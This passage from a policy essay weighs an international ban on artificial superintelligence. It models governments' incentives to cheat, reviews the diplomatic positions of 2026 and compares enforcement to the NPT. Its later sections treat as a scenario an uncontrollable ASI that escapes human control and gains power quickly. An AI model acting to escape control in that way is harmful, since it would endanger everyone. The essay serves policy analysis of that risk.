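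Experts disagree about the size of the danger. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. *If Anyone Builds It* treats disaster as close to certain, but concedes that a reckless government might build such an AI if it saw a 95 per cent chance of gaining wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

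A simple model shows how much this estimate matters. Score winning the race as +1, losing it as −1, a general halt as 0 and a catastrophe as −*C*, and let *p* be the chance that building ASI ends in catastrophe. Suppose the leading country would win an open race four times out of five if no catastrophe occurred. It should prefer a halt when

*C > 0.6 × (1 − p) / p*

If everyone else has stopped, a country that secretly continues can be sure of winning unless there is a catastrophe. If it expects never to be caught, it has no reason to cheat only when

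*C > (1 − p) / p*

| Believed chance of catastrophe | How bad catastrophe must be for the leader to prefer a halt | How bad it must be to remove the temptation to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59 times as bad as winning is good | 99 times |
| 5% | 11 times | 19 times |
| 10% | 5.4 times | 9 times |
| 50% | 0.6 times | 1 time |

A government's temptation to cheat on a ban is always harder to remove than its objection to one. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a government that considers catastrophe seven times as bad as victory is good would sincerely support a ban and still gain by secretly breaking it. Inspections would therefore be necessary even among governments that shared Browne's fears. At that risk, a government would lose by cheating only if it considered catastrophe more than nine times as bad as victory is good. Most people would say extinction is far worse than that, but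 the nuclear powers have for decades accepted some risk of destruction to gain an advantage. A leader who thinks the danger is close to zero would not be deterred, however bad they considered catastrophe.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

Many governments were worried about AI by September 2026. At the UN General Assembly, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned it, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Finland and Norway led a declaration that AI must stay under human control. It had the support of 22 countries according to the Future of Life Institute's president (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*), or 21 according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). The United States and China were not among them. Secretary-General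 António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from advanced AI, including loss of human control. France had called the meeting, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face argued for international cooperation and common testing standards. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

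Two days later the White House announced that it had agreed with China to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of what it called "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The name is misleading because Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", uses "super intelligence" for all AI. China's statement on the agreement refers simply to AI, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In mid-November the next round of talks was still pending, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

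Trump restated his position on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. He told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish agency Anadolu, gives the word as "globalist" instead of "robust". A president who objects only to globalist rules might still accept American ones, but either version rules out a treaty with an international inspectorate.

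At the same summit, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He did not propose a ban, and he urged other countries to use more AI in industry. Days earlier, Washington had moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips (Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026)). LawAI would count this move as useful leverage if a deal were in prospect. Without one, the move gives China another reason to rely on its own algorithms.

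### Whether one violation would be fatal

If a single ASI could be fatal, an AI ban would have to work better than the NPT has. Four countries have built their first bomb since the treaty took effect in 1970: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. That is an average of one every 14 years. If secret or non-member projects produced ASI at the same rate, with equal odds every year, the chance of avoiding one would be roughly 49 per cent over ten years, 24 per cent over 20 and 12 per cent over 30.

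To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 30 years, a ban could allow only one successful programme every 285 years on average, so it would have to work about 20 times as well as the NPT. Three of the four countries had not joined the treaty when they built their bombs, so they never broke it. But an ASI built by a non-member would be just as dangerous as one built by a member.

The argument depends on the first ASI being both uncontrollable and quick to act. If its builders could control it, the result might be a dictatorship or a war, which would be terrible but might not kill everyone. If it needed months to gain power, other governments might have time to shut it down. Nobody can show which of these would happen. Given the stakes, it is reasonable to plan for the worst case, though not to describe it as established.

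A ban that eventually fails could still be useful. Scher and colleagues want a halt to last until researchers know how to build ASI safely. A ban that failed after 14 years would have given researchers 14 more years to find out, which could be enough.

A government could also break the ban without building ASI. By mid-2025 developers had trained several models above the MIRI draft's limit, and none was superintelligent. A government that secretly broke the limit soon after the ban began would most likely produce another model short of superintelligence, and the other parties could find the violation, stop it and improve their inspections, as the IAEA did after Iraq. But the parties could learn from such failures only while the limit stayed well below the scale at which training becomes dangerous, and better algorithms would reduce that margin every year.
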